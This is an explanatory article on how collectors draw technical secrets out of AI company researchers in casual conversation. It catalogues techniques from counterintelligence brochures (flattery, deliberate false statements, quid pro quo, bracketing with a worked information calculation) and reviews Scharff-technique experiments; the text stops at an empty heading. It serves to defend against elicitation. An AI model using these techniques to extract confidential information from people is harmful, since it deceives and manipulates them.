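# Conversational elicitation of technical secrets at AI conferences and social events

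## What is elicitation?

Elicitation means using seemingly ordinary conversation to get information that the other person did not mean to give. Intelligence services train their officers in it, and security agencies warn engineers and scientists about it. It matters to companies that build AI models because some of their secrets are short enough to reveal in conversation.

Suppose a researcher from one of these companies is at a conference party. A man she has just met says he admires her team's new model, and adds that it must have been miserable to wait six months for it to train. She says it took eleven weeks, and would have taken nine without a restart. They move on to talking about restaurants. He never asked her a question, but he now knows how long the company's main training run lasted, which the company has never published, and that it went wrong at least once. If he already knows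 how many chips the company used, and of what kind, he can make a fair estimate of how much computation went into the model.

The man and the model are invented, but the pattern is standard. In counterintelligence terms, he is the collector, who seeks the information, and she is the target, who has it. The Defense Security Service's *Elicitation and Recruitment*, a brochure for employees of American defence contractors, defines elicitation as "the strategic use of conversation to subtly extract information" about people, their work and their colleagues. The service is now the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, or DCSA. The collector guides casual talk towards the subject he wants, with direct or indirect questions, and may have a cover story ready to explain his interest.

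Official definitions differ on what stays hidden from the speaker. The *Counterintelligence Glossary* (2014), a compilation for American counterintelligence staff, includes one from joint military doctrine, in which the collector conceals the intent of the conversation. In another, from a 2006 Intelligence Science Board study of interrogation, the source is unaware of giving away anything of value. If the researcher at the party realised a second later that she shouldn't have mentioned the eleven weeks, it would no longer be elicitation under the second definition, but it still would be under the first, as long as she took the man for a friendly stranger. The first seems more useful, since people often notice that they have said too much without realising that anybody wanted them to. Elicitation, then, is steering a conversation to get non-public information without the speaker noticing that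 the collector is seeking it.

The Defense Security Service also says the method is attractive because it is non-threatening, hard to recognise as an intelligence technique, and easy to deny. If the researcher challenged the man, he could say he was only making conversation, and she could not show otherwise. People often do the same thing innocently. The brochure's example is finding out what a relative would like as a present without revealing the purpose.

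Elicitation can still fail in two opposite ways, which George Bull described in a 1970 article, then secret, in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*. A cautious collector may keep his remarks so general that they bring out nothing of value. One who asks too directly makes the other person suspicious, and the conversation ends. The *Counterintelligence Glossary* reprints Bull's description.

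### How it differs from other methods

Someone could get the same eleven-week figure from the same researcher in other ways. The simplest way to distinguish the methods is by what the target knows about the exchange and what she intends.

A person under interrogation knows that someone wants information from her. The U.S. Army's *Human Intelligence Collector Operations* (2006), the manual for soldiers who question people for intelligence, defines interrogation as the systematic questioning of a person in the questioners' custody, who may intend to cooperate fully or to resist. Debriefing is milder, and the source is usually free and usually willing. Both can overlap with elicitation, because the Army counts elicitation, along with interrogation and debriefing, among the methods a collector can use in the questioning phase, so a prisoner can know that he is under interrogation and still not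 notice which of his remarks the interrogator was after.

Recruitment differs on both counts. It means getting someone to cooperate in providing sensitive or classified information, which that person then intends to provide. The Department of the Interior's *Elicitation & Recruitment* (2020) describes a long assessment before the offer, or "pitch", by which time the target probably knows that something dubious is going on. Money is a frequent inducement, but an intelligence service may also appeal to ideology, ego or a wish for revenge, or use blackmail. Elicitation often comes earlier in the same process. According to the Defense Security Service, one of its goals is to test whether a person will talk about sensitive subjects at all, and so whether she is worth recruiting. A conversation may therefore be useful to an intelligence officer even if it reveals no secret.

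In bribery, the target knowingly and deliberately sells something. Paid consulting can be less clear. Expert networks are firms that connect specialists with clients who want information they can't find in public. They have legitimate uses, but *Safeguarding Academia* (2025), a bulletin from the US government's lead counterintelligence office, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC), warns that such a firm can hide who the final client is. An engineer on a call arranged by one of these firms knows she is being paid for her knowledge, but she may not know who is receiving it or that only one of the questions matters to the client.

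Phishing usually deceives the victim about who is asking. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as using fake or misleading emails, messages or websites to trick people into handing over passwords and other sensitive data. The victim knowingly types in her password because she thinks the page belongs to her employer. An elicitor need not lie about who he is. He may give his real name and university and wear a badge that confirms both.

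In elicitation, the target talks to the collector willingly but doesn't intend to tell him anything that matters. Eavesdropping doesn't need her cooperation, because she is talking to someone else and doesn't know the collector is listening, whether through a planted microphone or from the next table.

### Who does the asking

Government brochures are written mainly to guard against collectors who are intelligence officers. These officers are trained, and they may be as interested in the person as in the information. DCSA's *Conferences, Conventions, or Tradeshows* warns that foreign collectors may pose as potential customers, attendees, exhibitors or scientists.

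Many of the people who worry counterintelligence agencies are genuine scientists or customers. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, or ODNI (2026), calls them non-traditional collectors: academics, students, researchers, and business or technology professionals who acquire information or technology that supports a foreign government's goals, without being tasked, trained or paid by its intelligence service. They can be American citizens. They can also act unwittingly, which makes the category very wide. A doctoral student who hears a good idea in a hallway, takes it home and uses it in a state-funded laboratory might qualify, even though conferences exist to encourage this kind of exchange. ODNI's three examples are much starker. They involve thousands of copied files, illegally exported aircraft parts, and a conspiracy to steal trade secrets, and casual conversation does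 not appear as the means in any of them. ODNI acknowledges that foreign researchers make valuable contributions, and NCSC says its concern is with China's government, the Communist Party and the intelligence services, not with Chinese people.

A competitor's employee wants to know whether to copy a method or avoid it. He may have been assigned to find out, or he may be working on a similar problem. Recruiters have an honest reason to ask what a candidate built and how, since it is hard to judge her otherwise, and to ask about her colleagues. But others can use recruiting as cover. NCSC describes a South Korean consulting firm that advertised for American semiconductor experts at more than $300 an hour and was a front for the Chinese military.

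Investors ask detailed technical questions because they are about to risk money on the answers. According to ITPro's *'Foreign threat actors' are targeting US tech startups to steal IP*, American security agencies have warned that foreign adversaries use investments to gain access to startups' sensitive data. ODNI's *U.S. and Canadian Intelligence Partners Issue Guidance to Protect Western Tech Startups* (2025) gives a related warning about international pitch competitions, where founders seeking funding volunteer information about their technology to a panel, so the organiser can obtain it just by holding the event.

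Journalists also belong on the list. A reporter who lets a conversation over drinks drift toward how long a training run took is using elicitation, even though she means to inform the public and not to build a rival model. The company may be just as unhappy to see the number published. If she gives her name and newspaper and asks the question directly, she is not eliciting in the sense used here, because the target knows what she wants.

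Any of these people could say, "I heard you had trouble keeping the big run stable." So could a graduate student whose own run crashed last week. Their purposes differ, and some are more legitimate than others (whether they are legal depends on more than the conversation). But the target hears the same words from each of them and has nothing else to go on. She can judge whether the answer is public much more easily than whether the person asking is what he seems.

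### Why people answer

The FBI and DCSA both publish guides to elicitation, and the SECURE Center's *What are elicitation attempts?* (2025), a short briefing for American academics, refers its readers to them. The explanation that the agencies give for the method's success is a matter of ordinary human nature more than of clever questions. The Defense Security Service lists seven tendencies that a trained elicitor tries to exploit:

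- People want to be polite and helpful, even to someone they met a minute ago. Refusing to answer a friendly remark feels rude.
- They want to seem well informed, above all about their own profession. "I don't know" is a hard thing for a specialist to say at a specialists' party.
- When someone praises or encourages them they go on, and show off a bit.
- They correct other people's mistakes. This is what caught the researcher with the eleven weeks.
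- They underestimate what a piece of information is worth, especially if they don't know how else somebody could use it.
- They assume that others are honest, and dislike being suspicious.
- They want to bring others round to their opinion. It is difficult to win an argument about whether a training method works without mentioning the experiment that settled it, and that experiment may be unpublished.

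The tendency to underestimate the value of information probably does the most damage, because it affects even people who are trying to be careful. A researcher may guard the big secrets well but give no thought to mentioning the length of a training run or the name of a supplier. Collectors can combine such remarks, each harmless on its own, into a sensitive fact, which is called aggregation. The Defense Security Service warns that unclassified facts gathered over a long period can together give an adversary a classified look at a programme.

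The list comes from practitioners, and the brochure cites no experiments to support it. It is still plausible, because scientists try to cultivate most of these habits. Conferences would be of little use if nobody helped strangers, corrected errors or argued from results.

### The AI terms

Readers need a few terms to follow what an AI researcher might let slip. A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, which determine how it turns an input into an output. Most of them are weights, which set the strength of the connections inside the model, and people in the field use "model weights" loosely for the whole collection. Training produces these numbers. The model processes examples, and an algorithm, rather than a person, repeatedly adjusts the numbers to reduce the model's mistakes. One complete training process is called a training run.

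For a language model, the examples consist of tokens, which are common sequences of characters that may or may not be whole words. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) uses GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, as an example. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and its small version has 124 million parameters. Reading those parameters aloud at one per second, without stopping, would take almost four years. Today's leading models are far larger, so no one is going to reveal a model's weights in conversation.

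Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns general patterns from an enormous amount of data. Bengio and colleagues say this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model in post-training. One of the main methods is reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs and penalises it for bad ones. The reward may come from human judgements or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct.

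Compute is the computing power this work uses. Developers usually measure the amount that went into a model in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. The total depends on how many chips ran, how fast and for how long, which is why the party guest cared about the eleven weeks. Outsiders also have legitimate reasons to want these figures. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about pretraining, sets out criteria that give a company credit for publishing its compute to at least one significant figure, the duration of the final run, and the type and amount of its hardware. Many companies keep such details private, and Bengio and colleagues accept that limits on disclosure are sometimes necessary to protect trade secrets, even though they make independent study harder.

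The last term, algorithmic insight, means knowledge of how to train or run a model better. It may be a method, a good value for a setting, or the knowledge that an approach that looks promising on small models fails on large ones. Someone can share that last kind of insight in a sentence, and it may save the listener months of work.

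## How do the catalogued techniques work?

Counterintelligence agencies publish lists of the ways a collector may get someone to reveal a technical secret. The best known, the FBI's brochure on elicitation, describes about twenty techniques in a line or two each, usually with a sample remark. Many of them overlap, and plenty of people use them without knowing they have names. Flattery, deliberate false statements, quid pro quo and bracketing deserve the most attention, because many of the others are variations on them. In each, the collector makes a remark to which the reply that feels natural contains the information. The agencies say little about when the techniques fail, but the way each one works suggests some answers.

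### Flattery

The FBI describes flattery as praise that coaxes a person into providing information. Its example is "I bet you were the key person in designing this new product." A 2013 leaflet from the US Naval Criminal Investigative Service (NCIS) uses the same example.

That remark contains a guess about who did the work, and ignoring it is awkward. If the guess is right, the easiest way for the target to accept the compliment is to say a little about what she did. If it is wrong, she has to say whose work it was to be honest. DCSA's *Elicitation* (2021), a brochure for employees of defence contractors, describes both reactions. Some people brag and others credit their colleagues, but either way they are now talking about the subject that interests the collector.

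Flattery appeals to people's wish to feel appreciated and to believe that their work matters. CPNI's *Be Savvy About the Social Engineer* (2021), a guide from the British agency that is now the National Protective Security Authority, says that a manipulator may look for staff who feel they don't get proper recognition or who want to show off their expertise to their peers. A company that publishes little about its models probably employs many such people, since they can't point to a paper to show what they contributed.

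Suppose a stranger tells a researcher he has heard she is the reason her company's new model handles long documents so well. She replies that it was mostly the data team, and that she only worked out what order to feed the documents in. She is being modest and probably feels she has revealed nothing, but the stranger now knows that the improvement came from the data rather than the model's design, that the order of the documents mattered, and which team to talk to next.

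A variant is to praise the target's judgement and ask for her opinion. In one of NCIS's sample lines, the elicitor remarks that her job sounds exciting, then adds, "I'm sure you have some great ideas on…" Her opinion about which methods will work next year may rest on experiments she ran this year, but it seems to belong to her, whereas the results belong to her employer.

General praise tends to fail because the target can just say "thank you". Most engineers would say little more in response to DCSA's example, "Boy that thing is really cool", unless they were standing beside the thing at an exhibition. Praise that is too lavish or too well informed may make the target suspicious. Even when flattery gets someone talking, what the collector hears may be inaccurate, because people who are showing off may exaggerate the result or their part in it.

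### Deliberate false statements

Here the collector says something wrong, hoping the target will correct him. In the FBI's example, he claims that everybody knows a certain process won't work and dismisses it as a dream of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. An engineer who recently got that process working will find it hard not to contradict him.

A deliberate false statement works because people tend to correct others, especially on subjects they know well. DCSA makes this point and adds that the collector may introduce the error by citing someone else's research or paper. This is safer for the collector because a target who disagrees is not contradicting him directly, so he can act pleasantly surprised and ask her to go on.

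Specialists usually explain why a claim is wrong, because "no, that's wrong" sounds abrupt on its own. The explanation is often more valuable than the correction. For example, the collector might say it's a pity nobody can train a large model mainly on text written by other models, because the quality always collapses. Many people at the conference sincerely hold this opinion. The researcher replies that it doesn't collapse if you keep about a third of the text human. (The figure is invented.) The collector has now learned that her company tried it, that it worked, and roughly what proportion they settled on.

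The same thing can happen in writing. The Defense Department's Center for Development of Security Excellence, which trains security staff, warns in *Foreign Collection Methods* (2024) that intelligence organisations send research papers to experts for review, hoping they will correct the mistakes. DCSA says that many review requests are harmless, but that some are attempts to get the reviewer to draw on sensitive work to correct or extend the paper. A reviewer has more time than someone at a party to think about what to disclose, but her professional duty to be thorough encourages her to disclose more.

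A collector needs to know the field fairly well to use this technique. If his deliberate error is too crude, the target may decide that he isn't worth talking to, and if it is too obscure, she may not know the answer. He also gains nothing if her correction only repeats what a published paper already says. Silence is hard for him to interpret, because a listener who lets a false claim stand may agree with it or may be distracted.

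### Quid pro quo

A collector can also offer information to get some in return. In NCIS's example, the collector says his organisation's infrared sensors are accurate only 80% of the time at a certain distance and asks whether the other person's are any better. *Foreign Interference Threats to Canada's Democratic Process*, a 2021 report from the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS), calls this the "give to get" principle.

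DCSA says the purpose is to make the target feel obliged to return the favour. The same brochure's list of human tendencies omits the wish to return favours, although this technique depends on it. A hint of secrecy strengthens the obligation. DCSA warns about openings such as "I shouldn't tell you this but" and "This is off the record", which present an ordinary remark as a confidence. The FBI lists the pretended confidence separately, as "confidential bait".

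The offer also sets the form of the reply. Someone who has just heard a percentage tends to answer with a percentage, or at least a comparison. Even if she says only "a bit better", the man with the sensors learns that hers are accurate more than 80% of the time. An AI researcher might hear, "We lost about a tenth of our chip time to hardware faults on the last run. Are you doing any better?" If she says "about half that", the collector has an estimate of 5%.

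NCIS notes that the collector's information may be true or false. If he made up his 10% figure, he gave up nothing in the exchange. If it was true and he works for a competitor, he gave away one of his employer's secrets to get one of her employer's, and may have lost more than he gained. Honest researchers swap this sort of information constantly, and both sides benefit. The target can't easily tell an honest swap from a dishonest one because she has no way to check his figure.

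The technique fails if she listens without sharing anything in return. She didn't ask for the information, so she has no obligation to reciprocate, although it may feel rude not to. The technique can also fail if she knows the real figure for his organisation, or if her own work offers no comparison. A person who says "I shouldn't tell you this" also shows her how he would treat anything she told him in confidence.

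### Bracketing

People who would refuse to state a figure will often comment on someone else's guess. In bracketing, the collector offers a high and a low estimate to draw out a more specific one. In the FBI's example, a speaker guesses that rates will rise to between five and fifteen dollars, and the other person says probably around seven. In DCSA's example, the collector asks whether a system has a range of 10 to 15 kilometres, and the other person answers "Yes, in the high end" or "Well, a little more than that."

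Elicitation relies on people's wish to be helpful and seem well informed, and on their feeling that a vague answer gives nothing away. A calculation shows how much a vague answer can reveal.

Suppose outsiders think a company trained its latest model on between 10 and 100 trillion tokens, and have no reason to favour any figure in that range. The collector says he would guess 20 to 40 trillion, and the researcher says "near the top of that". He takes her to mean between 30 and 40 trillion, so the range is now 10 trillion wide instead of 90 trillion.

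One way to measure what he gained is in bits, where one bit is the information needed to cut a range in half. The gain is the base-2 logarithm of the old width divided by the new one:

log₂(90 ÷ 10) = log₂ 9 ≈ 3.2 bits

Her five words narrowed the range by slightly more than three halvings. Most of that came from accepting his bracket at all, which she may not have thought of as an answer. It cut the range from 90 trillion to 20 trillion, which gave away about 2.2 bits of information. Saying "near the top" added only one more bit.

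Other honest replies to the same guess would have been worth different amounts:

| Reply to "20 to 40 trillion" | What remains (trillions of tokens) | Width | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Near the top of that" | 30 to 40 | 10 | 3.2 |
| "Somewhere in there" | 20 to 40 | 20 | 2.2 |
| "A little more than that" | about 40 to 50 | 10 | 3.2 |
| "More than that" | 40 to 100 | 60 | 0.6 |
| "Less than that" | 10 to 20 | 10 | 3.2 |
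| "I couldn't say" | 10 to 100 | 90 | 0 |

How vague a reply sounds is a poor guide to how much it reveals. "Less than that" and "more than that" sound equally vague, but here "less than that" reveals more than five times as much, because the collector's starting range had little room below the bracket. The target usually can't work this out on the spot, since she doesn't know that range.

The result doesn't depend much on the uniform prior. Someone who knows the industry might think in ratios and consider the figure as likely to be between 10 and 20 trillion as between 20 and 40 trillion. With that prior, "near the top of that" gives 3.0 bits of information instead of 3.2.

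A false reply harms the collector more than a vague one does. Suppose the true figure is 70 trillion, and the researcher said "near the top of that" because she wanted to mislead him or was thinking of an older model. He does the same calculation and believes he has gained 3.2 bits, but he has ruled out the right answer and is worse off than before he spoke. A careful collector allows for this possibility. If he thinks there is a 30% chance that her reply is unrelated to the true figure, his gain falls to about 1.5 bits, less than half of what it would be if he trusted her completely.

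He can recover some of the loss by asking someone else. DCSA notes that an answer lets the collector adjust his bracket for the next target. He might offer one of her colleagues "30 to 35", and a third person a narrower range. If each honestly picks a half, the range narrows from 10 trillion tokens to 2.5 trillion. If the colleague says the figure was far higher, he knows at least one answer is unreliable.

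Bracketing fails if the other person doesn't know the number. It also fails if the collector's bracket is as wide as his own uncertainty, since he then learns nothing new from a "yes". And even if both people are honest, the collector will get the wrong figure if they are counting different things. A developer may train a model on some of its text more than once, so one person may count each token once while the other counts every repetition.

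### The rest of the catalogue

Several techniques provoke the target into defending something. In the FBI's examples, a collector criticizes a company by asking how it won a contract when everybody knows that a rival has better engineers, or feigns incredulity by saying that nobody could have designed and built the product so fast. An earlier FBI handout for scholars, *Counterintelligence Threat to Academic and Scientific Travelers* (2011), lists "opposing stand" and "disputing accuracy", which seem to be the same idea. DCSA adds that the collector may attribute the criticism to the news or to something he heard, so that he doesn't seem hostile.

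Expressing doubt can keep a target talking longer than making a false statement. She can correct a wrong number by giving the right one, which ends the exchange. But a man who says he still doesn't see how her team trained the model so cheaply can stay unconvinced for as long as she keeps explaining. The details that would convince him, such as how many chips the team used or which stage they skipped, are likely to be unpublished. But people don't tolerate a stranger's contempt for long, and some will walk away.

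Feigned ignorance exploits the habit of teaching. DCSA says that collectors often use it in academia, because playing the student puts a lecturer into a familiar frame of mind for sharing information. A visitor at a poster session might tell a researcher that he is new to the field and has never understood why large training runs become unstable. The textbook answer is public, but she may illustrate it with a recent failed run at her company. She may become suspicious if he then asks a question that only a specialist would think of. DCSA's *Personal Contact* lists a related sign of an approach, a casual acquaintance who seems to know more about the target's project than the target would expect.

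With other techniques, the collector implies that the secret is already out. When using assumed knowledge, he pretends to have information or acquaintances in common with the target. In the FBI's example, he mentions what "the computer network guys" he used to work with told him. Quoting reported facts is similar, except that he attributes the information, real or invented, to a news report or an analyst. CPNI describes how someone can use details from social media and a company's website to create the illusion of insider knowledge, and so seem trustworthy. Creating this illusion is one of a set of tactics named after the German interrogator Hanns Scharff.

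An employee's confirmation turns a rumour into a fact, which is more valuable to a competitor, but the target may see no harm in confirming what everyone knows. The FBI's "leading question" gets this confirmation through a yes-or-no question with an assumption built into it. For example, someone might ask a researcher whether training has been any faster since her team split it between two data centres. Because she is thinking about the speed, she may not notice that either answer confirms the split.

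The remaining large group of techniques steers the conversation toward the subject the elicitor wants to learn about. According to the Defense Security Service's *How to Prepare for Conferences, Conventions & Trade Shows*, a skilled elicitor can do this without asking questions that reveal what he is after. The FBI calls one such technique "macro to micro". For example, a conversation begins with the economy, moves on to government spending and then to defence budget cuts, and ends with how those cuts would affect the target's own programme. At an AI conference, the elicitor might begin with the price of electricity.

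An oblique reference is a question about one subject that reveals something about another. In the FBI's example, a question about who caters an office party may really be about how outside suppliers get into the building. In DCSA's slightly different version, the collector talks about a foreign or civilian system that resembles the target's and waits for her to compare it with her own. An AI researcher discussing a rival's published model could easily make such a comparison, for instance by saying that its context window (the amount of text it can handle at once) is about half the size of what her team has working.

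The collector may also avoid the experts and ask people about an organisation they don't belong to, which the FBI calls targeting the outsider. A supplier, a former colleague or a spouse may know a good deal and have had no briefing on what to keep quiet. CPNI makes a related point about people inside the organisation, such as receptionists, personal assistants and sales staff, who handle a great deal of information that nobody thinks of as sensitive and whose job includes helping strangers. The questions can be small. In CPNI's example, a manipulator is unlikely to ask for an access code, but he may ask whether the codes change often and which team looks after them. At an AI company, he might ask whether the night shift in the data centre has been busy lately and who orders the chips.

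A few techniques only keep people talking. In word repetition, the collector repeats a key phrase from what the target just said, with apparent interest, and she expands on it. In the good listener technique, the collector lets people complain. DCSA gives the example "Boy I am so behind at work". If the collector answers with sympathy, the target may reveal missed deadlines, staff shortages or a lack of equipment. Shared interests, real or pretended, help start a conversation, but they can also lead into a question about the target. In one of NCIS's sample lines, a stranger says that his brother served in Iraq too, then asks which unit the target's brother was in.

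### How collectors combine them

The man at the party who learned about the eleven-week training run used three of these techniques in one remark. He praised the model, which started a friendly conversation about her work. He gave the wrong length for the training run, which she corrected. He also said the wait must have been miserable, which invited her to complain, and she told him about the restart. If she had said only that the run took less than six months, he could have followed with a bracket by asking, "What, three or four?"

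Each technique makes up for a weakness in another. Flattery gets people talking but doesn't control what they talk about. A false statement can target a single fact, but it sounds odd from someone who has just walked up. If the collector volunteers some information first, a later guess at a number can seem like part of the same exchange. The collector doesn't have to follow a script and can switch to doubt if praise gets no response, because the switch will look like an ordinary change of mood.

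The FBI says that a good elicitor using "macro to micro" moves from general subjects to specific ones and then back to general ones, such as restaurants, so that the sensitive part falls in the middle. The usual explanation is that people remember the beginning and end of a conversation best. Psychologists have found this pattern in memory for lists of words, but a party conversation is not much like a list, and the agencies cite no test of the idea. A simpler reason is that a pointed remark stands out at the start, when the two people don't know each other. At the end, it would be the last thing the target heard, and she could wonder about it on the way back to her hotel. DCSA describes the same arrangement in written surveys, which surround the few questions a collector cares about with other reasonable ones.

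Elicitation can involve several collectors or several employees. The Defense Security Service warned exhibitors about groups of people asking questions at once, which gives the person at the booth less time to consider each answer. It also warned about visitors who return repeatedly to the same booth to speak to different employees. CPNI uses the term "mosaic attack" for combining answers collected from different employees over a longer period.

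The setting can also help collectors. According to DCSA, they often prefer to meet people away from the workplace, where people are more relaxed and less careful, and where there may be alcohol. The FBI's handout for travelling scholars describes hosts who plan such long days of visits and events that their guests become tired and pliable, while drivers and guides ask them questions along the way. Some approaches take much longer than an evening. DCSA tells contractors to watch for a business contact who starts with matters both sides are authorised to discuss, then asks for a little more each time.

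### How the official lists compare

Agencies outside the United States publish much shorter lists. The CSIS report covers elicitation in a few lines and names two techniques, the false statement and "give to get". Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), part of the domestic intelligence service MI5, issues guidance to politicians and their staff. As described in a House of Lords Library briefing (2026), the guidance mentions casual conversation and requests for insider information, but gives only one specific technique, the false statement.

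Australia's domestic security service, ASIO, describes warning signs instead of naming techniques. Its *Recognising hostile intelligence activity* identifies the sign of elicitation as probing questions that go beyond what the conversation needs. ASIO's *Managing the Espionage and Foreign Interference Threat While Travelling Overseas* lists meetings, conferences and social events among the places where travellers may encounter elicitation. It warns that some people can skilfully steer a conversation, but doesn't explain how.

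The table shows which documents list each of the four main techniques as a form of elicitation.

| Document | Flattery | False statement | Quid pro quo | Bracketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBI brochure | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| FBI, 2011 handout for scholars | yes | yes | no | no |
| DCSA, 2021 brochure | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| NCIS | yes | no | yes | no |
| SECURE Center | yes | no | no | no |
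| CSIS | no | yes | yes | no |
| NPSA, in the House of Lords Library briefing | no | yes | no | no |
| ASIO, guide to hostile activity | no | no | no | no |

Some of the blanks need qualifying. CSIS does mention flattery, but as a way to influence voters and communities. ASIO mentions an implied quid pro quo, which seems to mean an exchange of favours, as a sign that foreign influence is turning into interference.

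Only the FBI brochure and DCSA include bracketing, probably because of who the guidance is for. CSIS and NPSA were writing for people in politics, who know about plans, opinions and relationships but seldom keep an exact figure secret. DCSA writes for engineers whose secrets are often numbers. AI researchers are in much the same position as those engineers, so the American lists probably suit them better than the guidance for politicians. NPSA's guide for British academics, *Countries and Conferences* (2024), names no techniques. It advises them to be clear beforehand about which areas of research they can discuss, and to be polite but firm if someone presses them for more.

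The agencies also disagree about whether a direct question counts as elicitation. DCSA's 2021 definition requires the target to be unaware that she is a target. The FBI's 2011 handout puts "direct questioning" first in its examples of elicitation, and the Defense Security Service included overt questions about classified information. Including direct questions may be sensible in advice for travellers, who need to be ready for blunt questions as well as subtle ones, but it blurs the difference between elicitation and simply asking.

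The lists are probably not independent where they agree. The sample lines about the key designer, the infrared sensors and the brother in Iraq are almost identical in the NCIS leaflet and the FBI brochure. CSIS and NPSA both describe a "threat actor" who provides incorrect information "in the hope that" the other person will correct it. Agencies that work closely together have good reason to reuse each other's explanations, but if they did, seven documents that mention overlapping techniques are much weaker evidence than seven separate investigations would be.

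The lists draw on the experience of people who have used these methods or investigated them. That experience may be extensive, and much of it is presumably classified. The published versions don't include figures on how often each technique has been tried or how often it worked. Even a well-briefed target can't be sure whether a conversation is innocent or has a purpose, and when NCIS asks how you can know, its answer is "You don't know, really."

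## Do the techniques work when tested?

Psychologists have been testing some of these techniques since the early 2010s. Most of their experiments copy the methods of Hanns Scharff, a German wartime interrogator. These experiments show fairly consistently that people reveal more to a friendly, well-informed talker than to someone who asks direct questions, and that they later underestimate how much they revealed. A few other experiments study gifts, the pleasure of talking about oneself, and chatbots built to extract personal details. None of the participants was guarding an employer's technical secret, so the results are better evidence for elicitation in general than for any single technique at a conference.

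### Hanns Scharff

Scharff was a German businessman living in South Africa who was on holiday in Germany when war broke out in 1939. The army drafted him, and because he spoke fluent English, he became an interpreter and then an interrogator for the air force. According to the Los Angeles Times' *FBI gets an unexpected lesson from a former interrogator for the Nazis* (2016), he questioned more than 500 captured Allied pilots, whose side had taught them to give only their name, rank and serial number.

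He began by watching his colleagues question prisoners. The psychologist Simon Oleszkiewicz, writing for CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, says Scharff noticed how the prisoners resisted. They said as little as possible, and they tried to work out what the interrogator was after so that they could withhold it. But they saw no point in hiding what he already knew. Oleszkiewicz and his colleagues sort the methods that Scharff built around these habits into five tactics:

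- He was friendly. He served coffee and took prisoners for walks in the countryside.
- He didn't press for information. He told stories, and left gaps in them for the prisoner to fill.
- He seemed to know everything already. He kept files on pilots and their units, drawn from newspaper clippings, radio logs and earlier interrogations, and he would open with a detailed account of what was in them.
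- He made claims for the prisoner to confirm or deny, where another interrogator would have asked a question.
- He showed no interest in anything new. If a prisoner let something slip, Scharff treated it as old or unimportant.

The last three work together. A prisoner who believes the interrogator has the whole story can't tell which part is missing, so he doesn't know what to protect.

One story about Scharff illustrates the use of a deliberate false statement. German commanders wanted to know why some American fighters fired red tracers, the bullets that leave a visible trail, while others fired white ones. Scharff remarked to a captured pilot that American industry must have run out of the chemicals for the red. The pilot replied that there was no shortage and that white tracers meant the plane was running out of ammunition. German pilots could then recognize when an opponent had little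 left to fire.

The Los Angeles Times takes the story from Scharff's own writing and from what he told his biographer, Raymond Toliver, who had been an American wartime pilot. The newspaper doesn't name the prisoner or cite a German record of the discovery. Scharff may well have told the story accurately, but people tend to improve stories about their own cleverness. He also wrote that he got useful information from all but about 20 of his prisoners, which would be a success rate of about 96%, but he decided for himself what was useful.

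Some former prisoners supported Scharff's reputation. May (2017), in *Eliciting Information from Sources and Suspects*, quotes Hubert Zemke, an American colonel who was sure that Scharff had got something out of him but added, "I haven't the slightest idea what". Successful elicitation would feel like this to the target, but a man who had given away nothing and had heard how good Scharff was might say the same.

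Scharff also had advantages that a collector at a conference lacks. His prisoners were alone in enemy hands, and some expected torture, so coffee and a walk must have been a great relief. Most people at a party are friendly, so friendliness there probably draws out less information.

### Testing his method

Oleszkiewicz, Pär Anders Granhag of the University of Gothenburg and their colleagues turned Scharff's tactics into a method they could test. An FBI-led unit that questions terrorism suspects has funded research on the method.

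Most of the experiments follow the same plan. A participant studies the details of an invented terrorist plot and plays an informant. The informant needs help from the police but also has reasons to protect the group, so he has to share some of what he knows but not all of it. He then talks to an interviewer, usually by phone. The interviewer uses Scharff's tactics with some participants and the "direct approach" with others. The direct approach is a mixture of open and specific questions, and most American military interrogators begin with it.

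In one of May's experiments, the informant knew 24 facts and the interviewer already had 12 of them, so an interview could produce at most 12 new ones. Two people who didn't know the hypotheses counted the new facts in each recording. The participants marked on one checklist what they thought they had revealed, and on another what they thought the interviewer had known beforehand.

In the first experiment, reported in *Eliciting intelligence from sources*, Granhag, Oleszkiewicz and a colleague compared Scharff's tactics with purely open questions and with purely specific ones. All three produced about the same amount of new information. The researchers attributed the disappointing result to their script, which had mixed the interviewer's display of knowledge with his claims. In later experiments, the interviewer showed what he knew before making his claims, and the tactics were compared with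 the direct approach instead.

The tactics did better with the new script. *Eliciting human intelligence* (Oleszkiewicz, 2016) reports three experiments: one by phone, one face to face with informants who were free to lie, and one with informants who varied in how much they knew and how willing they were to talk. *Eliciting Intelligence Using the Scharff-Technique* (May, Granhag and Oleszkiewicz) tested two versions of the claims. In *Gathering human intelligence via repeated interviewing*, interviewers questioned each student three times. In *Eliciting Human Intelligence with the Scharff technique*, a master's thesis (Webbink, 2020), participants listened to an interviewer's monologue before they answered.

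| Experiment | Participants | New information with Scharff's tactics |
|---|---|---|
| *Eliciting intelligence from sources* | 93 | About the same as with open or specific questions |
| Oleszkiewicz, by phone | 60 | More than with the direct approach |
| May and colleagues | 90 | More |
| Oleszkiewicz, face to face | 119 | More, if the interviewer's claims were correct |
| Oleszkiewicz, varied informants | 200 | More, especially from unwilling informants |
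| May, order of tactics | 93 | More |
| *Gathering human intelligence via repeated interviewing* | 66 | More, over the three interviews together |
| Webbink | 307 | More |

In *A meta‐analytic review of experimental tests of the interrogation technique*, Luke (2020) pooled the experiments published by then and concluded that the technique brings out more new information, makes the interviewer seem more knowledgeable, and leads people to underestimate how much they have revealed.

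That is decent evidence by the standards of the subject, but only for a particular script that trained interviewers delivered in a set order. Someone improvising at a party may be closer to the jumbled first version, which gained nothing. Granhag or Oleszkiewicz also took part in most of the experiments in the table, and independent groups have done much less testing.

Oleszkiewicz's summary for CREST also slightly oversimplifies the results when it says that the technique consistently produced more new information and hid the interviewer's purpose better. The first experiment showed no gain in information. May reports that in the next two, participants found the interviewer's purpose no harder to guess than under direct questioning.

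Counting new facts is also a crude measure, because it gives the date of an attack the same weight as the number of people in the group, while a collector may want only one fact. For an AI company, one remark about a failed approach could matter more than ten about the office. Luke calls for measures that correspond more clearly to practical outcomes.

### Why people misjudge what they said

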